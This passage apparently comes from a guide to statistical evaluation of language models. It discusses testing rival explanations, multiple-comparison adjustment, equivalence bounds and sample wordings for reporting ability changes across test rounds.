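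Some checks test a rival explanation directly. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that average reading scores fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025. Tiredness during the test might have been one cause. PISA assigns the order of subjects at random, so the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* could compare pupils who took reading in the first hour with those who took it in the second. In most countries, the decline since 2018 was even steeper among pupils who took reading first, which is strong evidence against tiredness as the main cause. Carelessness is harder to rule out, because the share of pupils who gave fast, wrong answers to simple questions that measure reading speed rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025.

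Evaluators should publish all their checks and comparisons, not just the striking ones. If nothing has changed and an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. *evalci* therefore adjusts for every comparison made, including those the user might not have reported.

### Wording the verdict

When the evidence shows an improvement, the report should give its size, interval and scope, and say what stayed fixed. With 40 anchors, it might read:

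> Between April and October, the model's ability on coding tasks rose by 0.30 logits (95% interval 0.08 to 0.52, including linking error from 40 anchors). On a task that the old model solved half the time, the new one should succeed about 57% of the time (52% to 63%). We used the same harness, token budget and grader in both rounds. The gain stayed between 0.21 and 0.37 when we left out any one topic or developer. We did not test what caused it.

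A non-significant change in ability is not enough to conclude that a change in difficulty explains the scores, because a small or noisy test can miss a real change in ability. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence bounds, which mark the largest change that would not matter. The evaluator sets these bounds before testing and concludes that ability stayed about the same only if the whole confidence interval for the change in ability lies inside them. Equivalence tests usually use a 90% interval, which tests each bound at the 5% level.

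> The score fell from 70% to 62%, but the model's ability hardly changed. We estimate a change of 0.01 logits (90% interval −0.17 to 0.19), within the 0.2 margin we set before testing. The new tasks were about 0.4 logits harder, which accounts for the fall.

With only five anchors, the evaluator may be unable to separate the two causes:

> After linking, the new model's estimated ability is 0.30 logits higher than the old model's (95% interval −0.03 to 0.63), but only five anchors connect the rounds. The results suggest an improvement, but we cannot rule out that the tasks became easier and the model's ability stayed the same. The developer has withdrawn the old model, so we could not rerun it on the new tasks.

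If no anchors or reference models connect the rounds, and no other assumption about difficulty is credible, evaluators cannot estimate a gain or an interval for it. They should then publish the two scores separately, without subtracting one from the other.
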